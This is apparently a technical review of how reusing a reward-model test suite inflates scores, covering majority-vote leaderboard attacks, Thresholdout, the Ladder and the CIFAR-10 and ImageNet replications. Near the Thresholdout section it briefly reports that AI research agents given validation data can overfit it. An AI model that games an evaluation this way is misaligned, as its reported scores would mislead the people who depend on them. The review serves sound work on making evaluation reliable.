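Critics have focused on the third, that the analyst already knows the population. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) calls this unrealistic, since an analyst who knows the true distribution has nothing to learn from the data. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) answers part of the objection by splitting the adversary into a sampler, who picks the population, and an analyst, who starts with no knowledge of it. It still obtains strong lower bounds, but relies on a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography is secure. It also shows that attacks built like the known ones require this assumption.

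For a suite of 1,000 pairs, n² is a million. The theorems leave out constant factors, so this is not an exact threshold, but a team that makes a few hundred queries is far below it. The theorems rule out a practical remedy that works for every analyst and any number of questions, but they leave plenty of room to improve on raw scores when there are fewer questions. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), the error of the best known general methods grows as k^(1/4)/√n while k is below n, whereas the worst-case error of raw scores grows as √(k/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 adaptive queries multiply the error by about 3 with these methods and by 10 with raw scores.

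### More answers to choose from

All the attacks so far guess between two answers. Feldman and colleagues studied tests with m possible answers per item, as in image classification, where m can be 1,000. They assumed that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the right answers, so the starting accuracy is 1/m. They proved that no attack using k queries, for k up to roughly n/m, can raise the suite score by more than about √(k/(nm)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Raising the score by the same amount therefore takes at least about m/2 times as many queries as with two answers.

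Their own attack fell short of this limit, which left open whether many classes protect even better. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, settled the question with an efficient attack that reaches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. With a single query, the attacker answers "class 1" for every item. If the score is at least 1/m, the attacker keeps those answers, and otherwise changes every answer to "class 2". With more queries, the attacker splits the items into groups and does much the same in each. As in the majority vote, only the final answers depend on the results.

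Real developers start with a good model, which weakens the protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a classifier that was right on 75.1% of them. Each variant of the attack used 5,200 queries. When they used the classifier's predictions only as a guide to which labels were likely, the score rose by 0.42 points. When they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the classifier was least confident, it rose by 1.44 points. When they also restricted each guess to the classifier's two top-ranked labels, it rose by 3.0 points. They suggest reading n as the number of items that are hard to classify, and m as the number of plausible answers for each.

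In a more realistic version of the running example, a reward model is reliably right on 600 of the 1,000 pairs and no better than a coin toss on the other 400, so its suite score and population accuracy are both 80%. An attacker leaves the 600 alone and runs the majority vote on the 400. After 100 queries, the vote is right on about 65.5% of those 400 pairs, a gain of 62 pairs. The suite score rises to 86% while population accuracy stays at 80%. This 6-point gap is smaller than the 10 points an attacker could gain by starting from pure guesswork, but it would still be large enough to decide most comparisons between reward models.

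Nobody in this literature studied reward models, so applying the many-classes result to them is an inference. A test such as RewardBench 2, which mostly asks for the best of four responses, should be somewhat harder to overfit than a suite of pairs with the same number of prompts. Under the formula, going from two answers to four reduces the worst-case gap by a factor of √2, which doubles the number of queries needed to reach the same gap. Calculating the weighted vote for 1,000 prompts and 100 queries gives a slightly smaller benefit. The score rises from 25% to about 35% with four responses, compared with 50% to 62% with two.

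Even this modest protection may disappear in practice, because if a reward model already identifies two of the four responses as bad, only two plausible answers remain. Extra responses also do little to reduce the winner's curse. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score depends on the number of prompts, not the number of responses per prompt, so the score of the best of 20 unrelated checkpoints would be just as inflated on either kind of test.

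### Which premises a reward-model team satisfies

The worst-case argument assumes that the suite returns exact scores, that the developer always follows those scores, and that the developer can submit any pattern of answers.

Reward-model teams usually see the total scores that the attack requires, and many see much more. In a suite with two responses per prompt, someone who sees which pairs a candidate got wrong can recover every answer from a single query by reversing the candidate's preference on those pairs. A team that built its own suite already has the answers. None of these teams needs a majority vote to cheat, so the attack matters mainly because it shows how much a developer could unintentionally learn about the answers from total scores.

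Developers vary in how closely they follow the suite scores. One who always keeps the top checkpoint acts on noise whenever its lead is due to chance. But developers usually choose the next data mix partly from some understanding of the problem, such as evidence that the model overrates long answers, and a change made for a good reason can improve population accuracy too. Automated searches, such as the instruction-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang tested, come closer to the worst case. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the vote as similar to the common practice of ensembling, so a team that averages or combines the reward models with the best suite scores also takes a small step toward it.

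The worst case assumes that a developer can submit arbitrary answers, which ordinary teams mostly cannot do. The attack depends on guessers whose errors are unrelated, but real candidates are trained on similar data and tend to fail on the same pairs. A large reward model could memorise 1,000 preferences, but only by training on them, which is contamination. Otherwise, the developer can only reach answer patterns that some training run happens to produce. To fit the noise, the developer would have to find changes to the data or settings whose accidental effects on the suite add up, and train another model to test each new change.

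## The reusable holdout

The best general methods for answering adaptive queries add noise to the answers, an idea that comes from privacy research. A hospital that publishes statistics wants readers to learn about its patients as a group but not about any one patient. A developer who reuses a suite similarly wants to learn how a reward model does on the whole population of pairs without learning about the 1,000 in the suite. If no answer depends much on any single pair, the developer can't use the answers to fit later candidates to those 1,000 pairs. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) first made this connection to privacy, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned it into a practical tool in *The reusable holdout*.

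### Hiding the influence of a single pair

Differential privacy makes "doesn't depend much" exact. Take two suites, D and D′, that differ in one pair. A randomized method of answering queries is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D and D′ and every set of possible results,

chance of a result in the set with D ≤ e^ε × (chance with D′) + δ.

When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so swapping one pair hardly changes how likely any result is. The δ allows for rare exceptions and is zero in the simplest version of the definition.

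Suppose the developer sees each suite score with random noise added from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The noise has a scale, or average size, of one percentage point. Swapping one of the 1,000 pairs moves the true score by at most 0.1 points, which makes any given noisy score at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely, so each noisy score has ε = 0.1.

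This definition suits adaptive work for two reasons. The ε values of successive answers add up, even if each query depends on earlier answers, so ten answers together have ε = 1. Nothing the developer does with the answers afterwards, such as changing the data mix or combining models, can increase ε.

Differential privacy limits the average selection gap. Under ε-differential privacy, replacing one pair in the suite with a fresh one changes the chance of choosing any given candidate by a factor of at most e^ε. The removed pair has no influence on the choice made after the swap, so the chosen candidate is right on it as often, on average, as on any pair from the population. The chosen candidate's average suite score in the original process is therefore at most e^ε times its average population accuracy. With ε = 0.05 and a population accuracy of 80%, the average selection gap is at most 4.1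 points. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, credit this observation to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

An average leaves room for occasional large errors. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, give a stronger theorem for the case δ = 0, which limits the chance of a large gap:

chance that suite score and population accuracy differ by more than ε ≤ 6 exp(−ε²n).

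ε sets both the privacy level and the size of the error. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.069, so the chosen candidate's suite score is within 6.9 points of its population accuracy, compared with 4.3 points for one candidate fixed in advance.

But keeping ε that low takes a lot of noise. A single answer needs noise with a scale of 1.4 points. With ten answers, each needs ten times as much, or 14 points, which would hide any realistic difference between candidates. A more refined rule for adding up ε, which allows a small δ, makes the noise grow with roughly the square root of the number of answers, but this helps mainly when there are many answers.

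### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout, the method in *The reusable holdout*, needs less noise because it reveals new information about the holdout only when necessary. In the original setting, an analyst randomly splits a dataset into a training set, which they can analyze freely, and a holdout, which they can access only through Thresholdout. For reward models, the red-team suite would be the holdout, and a companion set of pairs made by the same procedure would take the place of the training set.

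The operator chooses a threshold, a noise level σ and a budget. For each candidate, Thresholdout then does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's accuracy on the companion set and on the suite.
2. It adds Laplace noise to the threshold.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the noisy threshold, it returns the companion score and leaves the budget alone.
4. Otherwise it returns the suite score with a little noise added, takes one unit from the budget, and redraws part of the threshold's noise.
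5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The table shows three queries with a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 10. Candidate A comes from an early run. The developer then reads A's errors on the companion set and adds training data to fix them, which produces candidate B. Candidate C uses a milder version of the same data mix.

| Candidate | Companion score | Suite score | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
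|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 79.6% | 1.4 | 3.5 | 81.0% | 10 |
| B | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 81.9% | 9 |
| C | 85.0% | 82.4% | 2.6 | 4.1 | 85.0% | 9 |

For A, the developer learns only that the companion score is roughly right. B has overfitted the companion set, so Thresholdout returns a corrected figure (82.1% with −0.2 points of noise) and deducts from the budget.

Thresholdout can catch a badly inflated score, but its answers are too coarse to rank candidates a point or two apart. B and C, for example, have nearly the same suite score, but the developer sees 81.9% for B and 85.0% for C because C's overfitting was too small to trigger a correction. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. Two independent sets of 1,000 pairs typically give the same reward model scores 1.8 points apart, so a threshold of 2 points would often use up budget on differences due to chance.

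### The feature-selection experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 artificial data points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label of −1 or 1. They split the points evenly into a training set and a holdout. Because the labels were independent of the features, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure. It measured each feature's correlation with the label in both the training and holdout sets, and kept features whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough in both. From these it picked up to 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined their votes to predict the label. When the analyst used the holdout in the ordinary way, its classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on both sets across 100 repetitions, but it did no better than guessing on fresh data. Like the majority vote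 among guessers, the classifier combined many small chance correlations in the holdout.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04. A useless feature's correlations in the training and holdout sets typically differed by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training value, and the analyst learned very little about the holdout. The classifier still overfitted the training set but no longer overfitted the holdout, so comparing its accuracy on the two sets revealed the overfitting. When the two accuracies were within four points of each other, the accuracy Thresholdout reported could be off by up to four points.

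In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 features carried a weak signal. The best possible classifier for these data is right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier without overfitting the holdout.

The experiment is a fair demonstration of the mechanism, but it used a holdout ten times the size of the example suite and a procedure that overfits unusually badly. It also used less noise than the proof requires.

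### What the guarantee requires

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the formal guarantee. It has four parameters: an error limit τ, a failure probability β, a maximum number of queries m and a budget B. If the holdout is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population value until B queries have overfitted the training set. A query overfits when its training value differs from its population value by more than τ/2.

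The number of queries enters only through a logarithm, so Thresholdout can answer exponentially many as long as few of them overfit. For budgets of the size a reward-model team would use, the theorem's settings require

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ².

With 100 queries, 95% confidence, a budget of 10 and an error limit of 5 points, the holdout needs 55 million pairs. With a budget of one and a limit of 10 points, it still needs 1.4 million. With only 1,000 pairs and a budget of one, the error limit is 370 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

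The number is so large because the proof needs noise small enough to keep all the answers within 5 points but large enough to hide the effect of swapping one pair. To meet the first requirement, the proof sets the basic noise level at about 0.006 points, but swapping one pair in a suite of 1,000 can have an effect of 0.1 points. The suite must be far larger to make each pair's effect small enough for the noise to hide.

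### Are the constants too pessimistic?

Jung and colleagues concede that this line of research has had little impact on practice, largely because its guarantees only beat sample splitting on enormous datasets. Sample splitting is the trivial alternative of using a fresh part of the data for each query. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) makes the same complaint and adds that a worst-case guarantee has to cover an analyst who is deliberately trying to overfit.

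*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) later reduced the number of items needed to answer k queries within an error limit τ, using methods that add noise to every answer. The number fell from about √k/τ^2.5 to about √k/τ², ignoring logarithms, which is a factor of 4.5 when τ is 5 points. Jung and colleagues proved the same scaling more simply and with much better constants, and they give an explicit formula for adding normally distributed noise to every score.

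The table applies these results to 100 queries at 95% confidence. Each row uses Hoeffding's inequality or the formula from the work it names.

| Method | Pairs needed for 5 points | Pairs needed for 10 points | Error limit with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, all candidates fixed in advance | 1,700 | 415 | 6.4 points |
| Adaptive, fresh pairs for each query | 166,000 | 41,000 | 64 points |
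| Adaptive, noisy scores (Jung and colleagues) | about 320,000 | about 80,000 | about 92 points |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 (Dwork and colleagues) | 55 million | 14 million | none |

The improved analysis needs far fewer pairs than the original theorem for Thresholdout, although the two cover different methods. But it does worse than sample splitting at 100 queries and starts to do better only at around 300, so the objection still holds for a suite of 1,000 pairs.

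These figures describe what researchers can prove, and actual errors may be much smaller. Rogers and colleagues simulated up to 40,000 queries, some of them designed to overfit. With more than 5,000 items, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 within 10 points of the truth, even though the best known theorem gave no meaningful guarantee at those sizes. The most damaging queries they could construct also produced errors far below the proven limit, though their search doesn't rule out a better attack.

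Rogers and colleagues then built a method, Guess and Check, that turns good performance of this kind into a guarantee. It uses one part of the data to guess the answer to each query, with a margin of error, and checks the guess against the other part, the holdout. If the guess passes, the method releases it unchanged. Only failed checks widen later margins substantially, because only they reveal much about the holdout. In simulations with a target error of 10 points, the method beat sample splitting when there were about 2,000 items or more.

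Dwork and colleagues had proposed a simpler related method, SparseValidate, which reports only whether a check passed or failed. Its guarantee is the first here that is tight enough to be useful for the example suite. With 1,000 pairs and 100 queries, there is about 99% confidence that suite scores stay within 10 points of population accuracy, as long as no more than two checks fail. With an error limit of 5 points, the same formula doesn't allow even one failure.

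### Using it with reward models

The companion set should come from the same population as the red-team suite. Reward models usually learn from ordinary preference pairs, so their training accuracy is a poor guess at their accuracy on an adversarial suite. With a gap of about 60 points, like Starling-RM-34B's, almost every query would fail the check, and a budget of 10 would run out halfway through one round of 20 checkpoints. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds however the guesses are made, so a poor companion set wastes the budget but doesn't make the answers wrong.

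The obvious solution is to build 2,000 pairs and split them at random, which doubles the cost of the suite. Even then, if one half happens to be several points easier, nearly every checkpoint will fail the check, because neighboring checkpoints tend to fail on the same pairs. Training on the companion pairs would also use up the budget, because it inflates the companion score.

**Independent items.** Suppose the 1,000 pairs are really 250 questions with four variants each, and a reward model tends to get all four right or all four wrong. Swapping one question then moves the score by up to 0.4 points instead of 0.1, and hiding its influence takes four times as much noise. Variants of a question must also stay together when the pairs are split between the suite and the companion set. Otherwise, a developer who fixes an error on the companion set will partly fix its copies in the suite, and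 the check will miss the overfitting. Some of the theory extends to dependent items, but the basic version of that extension is much stricter, requiring ε = 0.0025 instead of 0.05 for an error limit of 5 points.

The guarantee covers only what the developer learns through Thresholdout, so the developer must have no other access to the suite. A public suite fails this condition if the team has already tuned models on it or on another test that shares its pairs. An in-house suite fails if the people who wrote it also choose the training data. Someone outside the development team would need to hold the pairs and run the queries, including those for routine plots of checkpoint scores.

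*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states this condition formally for AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and test it on a fixed benchmark. Its method, REUSE, tells the agent only which modification, if any, REUSE has accepted. In experiments with 200 rounds and evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 items, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final systems were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

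A suite of 1,000 pairs would make REUSE very conservative. If each round tests 20 candidates, and each candidate disagrees with the current model on 100 pairs, then by Sun and colleagues' formula an improvement must be about 4 percentage points to be reliably detected in the first round. In the tenth round, after three accepted changes, it must be about 7.5 points, so a candidate would have to be right on about 87 of the 100 pairs where it disagrees with the current model.

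With Thresholdout, developers can read the companion pairs that a reward model gets wrong, but reading its errors on the suite itself would void the guarantee. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that giving AI research agents access to the validation data can lead them to overfit.

Thresholdout could also return a score for each attack family, but in a family of 100 pairs, one pair can move the score by one percentage point, so hiding its influence takes ten times as much noise as for the whole suite. Each family score is also a separate query that can use up the budget. A team that wants to know which attacks still work would do better to use the companion set for that and use the suite only to measure overall accuracy.

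## The Ladder mechanism

Thresholdout is designed to keep its answer accurate for every candidate. A developer choosing among checkpoints doesn't need an accurate answer for every one, because most will be discarded.

### Tracking only the best so far

Blum and Hardt ask for one number to stay accurate: the population accuracy of the best candidate so far. Let P₁, P₂, …, P_k be the population accuracies of k candidates, each of which may depend on earlier feedback, and let R_t be the figure the developer sees after candidate t. The leaderboard error is the largest gap between that figure and the true best at any point in the run:

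leaderboard error = largest value, over all t up to k, of |R_t − max(P₁, …, P_t)|

This goal suits checkpoint selection. A developer choosing one checkpoint from a round of 20 does not need the exact scores of the other 19. Hardt says the goal also fits hyperparameter tuning and early stopping. When Malik and colleagues dropped three-pass training, for example, they could have made the same decision knowing only that a third pass had failed to beat the second. The goal is less suited to a developer who wants to plot how accuracy changes with the learning rate, since that plot needs the losing scores too.

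The weaker goal also avoids the impossibility results of Hardt and Ullman, which concern methods that must answer every adaptive query accurately.

### The algorithm

The Ladder shows the developer a new figure only when a candidate beats the old figure by more than a fixed margin, the step size η. Blum and Hardt write it for error rates. For accuracies, it runs as follows:

1. Set R₀ to minus infinity, so that the first candidate always gets a score.
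2. Compute the suite score S_t of candidate t.
3. If S_t is greater than R_{t−1} + η, set R_t to S_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, set R_t to R_{t−1}.
5. Show R_t to the developer and go on to the next candidate.

The table follows six checkpoints through a suite of 1,000 pairs with a step of two points.

| Checkpoint | Suite score (hidden) | Score to beat | Figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
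| 1 | 78.3% | none | 78% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 80% | 78% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 82% | 80% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 82% | 80% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 82% | 84% |

Checkpoint 4 got eight more pairs right than checkpoint 3, but the developer sees 80% again and keeps checkpoint 3. The developer also sees 80% for checkpoint 5, and can't tell that it did worse than checkpoint 4. Rounding also makes the real margin vary. Checkpoint 6 scored 83.1% but appears as 84%, so the next candidate has to score above 86%, a gain of almost three points.

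### Few possible histories

The proof that the Ladder works uses the same tree of possible candidates as before, but the tree is much smaller because the reported score stays the same at most steps. The score never falls, and each rise is at least η, so it can rise at most about 1/η times after its first value. A list of when the score rose and to what value is therefore enough to reconstruct everything the developer has seen.

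The count is easiest in a simplified version from Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, which shows the best suite score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Rounding already supplies a margin, so Zheng drops the separate one. With steps of ten points, the figure can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Over 100 candidates, the tree then holds about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible candidates, compared with about 10³⁰⁰ for exact scores. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, at 95% confidence,

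ε = √(ln(40 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴) / 2000) ≈ 0.137.

Rounding adds at most half a step, or 5 points, which brings the total limit to 18.7 points. This is well below the 59 points for exact scores after 100 adaptive queries, but it is still too large for choosing between checkpoints and well above the 6.4 points for a list fixed in advance. The two-point step in the table would raise the proven limit to 23 points, because smaller steps allow more histories.

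This trade-off produces the general bound. About 1/η rises, each of which can happen at any of k times, make the sampling part of the error roughly √(log k / (ηn)). Rounding contributes an error of about η. The two are equal when η³ is about log k / n, which gives a cube root. Blum and Hardt's own version has a slightly larger logarithm. With a well-chosen step, and with high probability,

leaderboard error ≤ constant × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

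The error bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, and it holds whatever strategy the developer follows. The bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes eight times as many pairs, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. Leaving out the logarithm, Zheng calculates that an error of one percentage point takes about a million items, and doubts that this is worthwhile, since the organiser of a competition could add those items to the training data instead. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the developer fixes all the candidates in advance.

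### Letting the data set the step

A good step size is hard to guess before development starts, so Blum and Hardt offer a parameter-free version. It compares each candidate with the current best on each of the n pairs, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires a gain of more than s/√n. If the candidate meets that threshold, the mechanism reports its score, rounded to the nearest 1/n.

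This margin is the standard error of the paired difference. If checkpoints 3 and 4 disagree on 40 pairs, the margin is 0.6 points and the Ladder reports the gain of 0.8 points. If they disagree on 100 pairs, the margin is 1.0 point and the Ladder does not report the gain. Neighbouring checkpoints disagree on fewer pairs than unrelated models do, so they need a smaller gain to exceed the margin.

Requiring an improvement of one standard error amounts to a significance test at about the 0.15 level, which is lenient. Blum and Hardt describe the test as heuristic because the candidates depend on earlier results and nothing corrects for the number of tests.

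Zheng found a way to exploit the mechanism, in which an attacker submits a list of guesses and then changes two of them at a time. If both changes are right, the score on 1,000 items rises by 0.2 points. Because the two submissions differ on only two items, the standard error of the difference is just 0.14 points, so the mechanism reports the gain and the attacker learns two answers. An ordinary reward-model team can't change two of its model's preferences at will, but it could still easily block this attack by requiring a minimum improvement of, say, half a point.

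### Blum and Hardt's experiments

In the first of two tests of the parameter-free version, Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack that had defeated the Kaggle-style leaderboard. Because the Ladder hides most scores, they strengthened the attack by letting the attacker keep only the guesses that set a new record. The final score still fell within the range expected for the luckiest of k random guesses.

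The attack fails because new records become rare. In a random order, the t-th guesser has a 1/t chance of beating all earlier ones. Even when no margin is required, 100 guessers therefore set only about five records on average, too few for a vote among them to gain much.

They then replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and the private one, which decided the winners, used 8,400. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped two places on the private leaderboard and reordered three on the public one. Differences that small were within the noise, because after correction for multiple tests, only two of the submissions ranked second to tenth on the public leaderboard differed significantly from the leader on the private data.

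The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. It couldn't show much protection against overfitting, because this competition had little of it. The replay also used submissions that people made while seeing ordinary scores, so it doesn't show how those people would have worked with less feedback.

### Noise, extra accounts and small suites

Hardt later found a way to keep setting new best scores. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a reward model that is reliably right on 600 of the 1,000 pairs and guesses on the other 400. The attacker deliberately gets most of the 600 wrong at first, then corrects a few dozen with each new set of guesses. Every submission beats the last one, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores. With a two-point step, the 600 easy pairs allow up to 30 increases. Real progress could have a similar effect without any bad intent, since each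 true improvement gives the developer another score from the suite.

Hardt used this idea to prove that the error can shrink essentially no faster than 1/n^(1/3) for any method that releases a score close to the true suite score whenever it updates, including both of Blum and Hardt's versions. His alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds Laplace noise to each comparison and each released score, and its error shrinks as 1/n^0.4, ignoring logarithms. If constants are ignored too, the error for a suite of 1,000 pairs would be about 6 points instead of 10. Any better rate would also improve on the best known methods for answering general adaptive queries, so Hardt expected further progress to be difficult.

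The constants are too large for this to work on a small suite. With 1,000 pairs, 100 candidates and a failure parameter of 5%, the step size in Hardt's proof is more than 100 percentage points, so no candidate after the first few could realistically trigger an update. Hardt notes that he chose the settings for the proof and not for practice. In his simulations, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack, but on 1,000 pairs that is still 9.5 percentage points, several times the differences a developer wants to detect.

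The Ladder is also weaker when several run at once. Zheng extended the proof to a participant with M accounts, each with its own record, and the bound grows to the order of (M log k / n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double it. If every submission comes from a new account, each candidate is the first on its record and gets its score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. A reward-model team would create extra accounts by giving each engineer a separate record or by starting a new record with each training run.

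*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) showed that small samples make overfitting to the leaderboard worse. The attacker submits one model per feature, keeps the last feature that improved the displayed score, and then tries adding each remaining feature to it. The simulated data had 120 samples, about 40 of which were used for the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds, the mean squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, while the expected error on fresh data was close to 1.

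This attack looks more like normal work than any other attack on the Ladder. A team follows the same procedure when it tries additions to its training data one by one, keeps the latest one that raised the score, and builds on it. Such a team would normally have far fewer additions to try and far more test items, so it should overfit much less. A stricter significance level also considerably reduced the overfitting from the attack.

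Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose LadderBoot, which adds random noise to the displayed score. It draws b new samples from the test results, with replacement, and shows their average score, whether or not the candidate set a record. They tested it on brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's prediction challenge, after shuffling the outcomes so that any apparent success was overfitting. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in all nine combinations of settings. In a simulated example, using ten resamples hid the jumps well, but using 100 or 1,000 did not.

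On the example suite, averaging ten resamples would add noise of about 0.4 points, which a developer could tolerate. But an attacker can submit the same model many times and average the noise away, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues still recommend limiting submissions or rejecting near-identical ones. Neighbouring checkpoints are near-identical, so a team that scores dozens of them would unintentionally average away some of the noise.

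### What a reward-model team gives up

The Ladder hides real improvements as well as accidental ones. If three successive changes each add 0.8 points of population accuracy, a two-point step may hide the first two. A developer who keeps building on unreported candidates can still reach a visible gain of 2.4 points, but one who returns each time to the last reported checkpoint loses all three improvements. A smaller step reveals more of these gains but also lets through more noise.

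The Ladder also does not remove the winner's curse, because a candidate can set a record through luck alone. In the earlier example of 100 equally good candidates, where the best score averages 83.2%, a Ladder with a two-point step would most often end at 82%, which is two points too high. The Ladder mainly limits how much a developer can exploit such luck afterwards.

A single figure also doesn't show which attack family still works. The Ladder could show the best score so far in each family, but the steps would have to be large, because a family of 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 points at 80% accuracy. Per-family scores also create many more ways to set a record. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if users may weight the criteria however they like, the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of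 criteria. It levels off at the order of √k, the size needed to answer k general adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy. A much smaller test is enough if each request is restricted to one criterion, because the number of possible records then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent every prompt to one of two models at random, and the final submission followed a majority vote of those that had done well. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final submission came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a reward-model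 team would make by hand, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a Ladder for AI research agents with coarser feedback, only one bit per candidate, but that helps even less with diagnosis.

The Ladder's bound, like Thresholdout's guarantee, holds only if the developer has no access to the suite except through the mechanism. If an engineer reads the pairs that a candidate got wrong and chooses training data to fix them, the bound no longer holds, however large the step.

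## What the ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle replications found

Thresholdout and the Ladder guard against errors that are possible in theory, but the theory doesn't show how often ordinary developers make them. Many researchers assumed these errors were common. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, for example, cites Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. From 2018 on, several teams measured this overfitting and found much less than expected.

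### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. By 2018, researchers had been tuning classifiers on its 10,000-image test set for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made about 2,000 new test images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by repeating the original procedure. The CIFAR-10 images came from a larger collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords, and most of the pictures under the relevant keywords were still unused. The team found the 25 most common keywords in each class and drew new pictures from them in the original proportions. One author picked candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and another discarded unclear ones. The team also removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. Nobody ran a classifier on the new images until the set was complete,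 so the choice of images couldn't depend on which ones were easy for the models to classify.

The 2018 study tested 30 models. A year later, Recht and colleagues tested 34 on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on a rebuilt version of ImageNet. They modeled the rebuilt version on ImageNet's validation set, which most papers use as a test set because its labels are public. They collected 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of almost all the original images. At least ten paid online workers saw each photograph and selected the ones that matched a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team sampled ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, then checked all 10,000 by hand.

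Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, with the models in each group ordered by original score.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
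| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest version) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The drops follow a regular pattern. A straight line predicts a model's new accuracy well from its old one:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

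ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes run from 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. The 2018 study had found a slope of 1.62 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models changed little. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the new leader on ImageNet had previously been fourth, 0.4 points behind the top model.

### What the slopes imply

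A drop in accuracy could mean that the old scores had a selection gap or that the new images were harder. One model's two scores aren't enough to tell which, so Recht and colleagues compared the drop across models. The more recent models came after more years of tuning on the same images. If adaptive overfitting caused the drop, these models should have larger selection gaps and lose more accuracy on the new images, so the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy would be below 1. In the earlier example, where a suite score rises from 80% to 88% while population accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the slope is 5/8, or about 0.63.

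Both measured slopes were above 1, so gains on the original test images came with larger gains on the new ones. For example, Shake-Shake with Cutout led the older ResNet-110 by 3.6 percentage points on the original CIFAR-10 test and by 7.8 on the new one.

However, a slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because harder images tend to spread strong models apart. A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration shows why. Suppose that image difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier with skill s is right on an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole test is then

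accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

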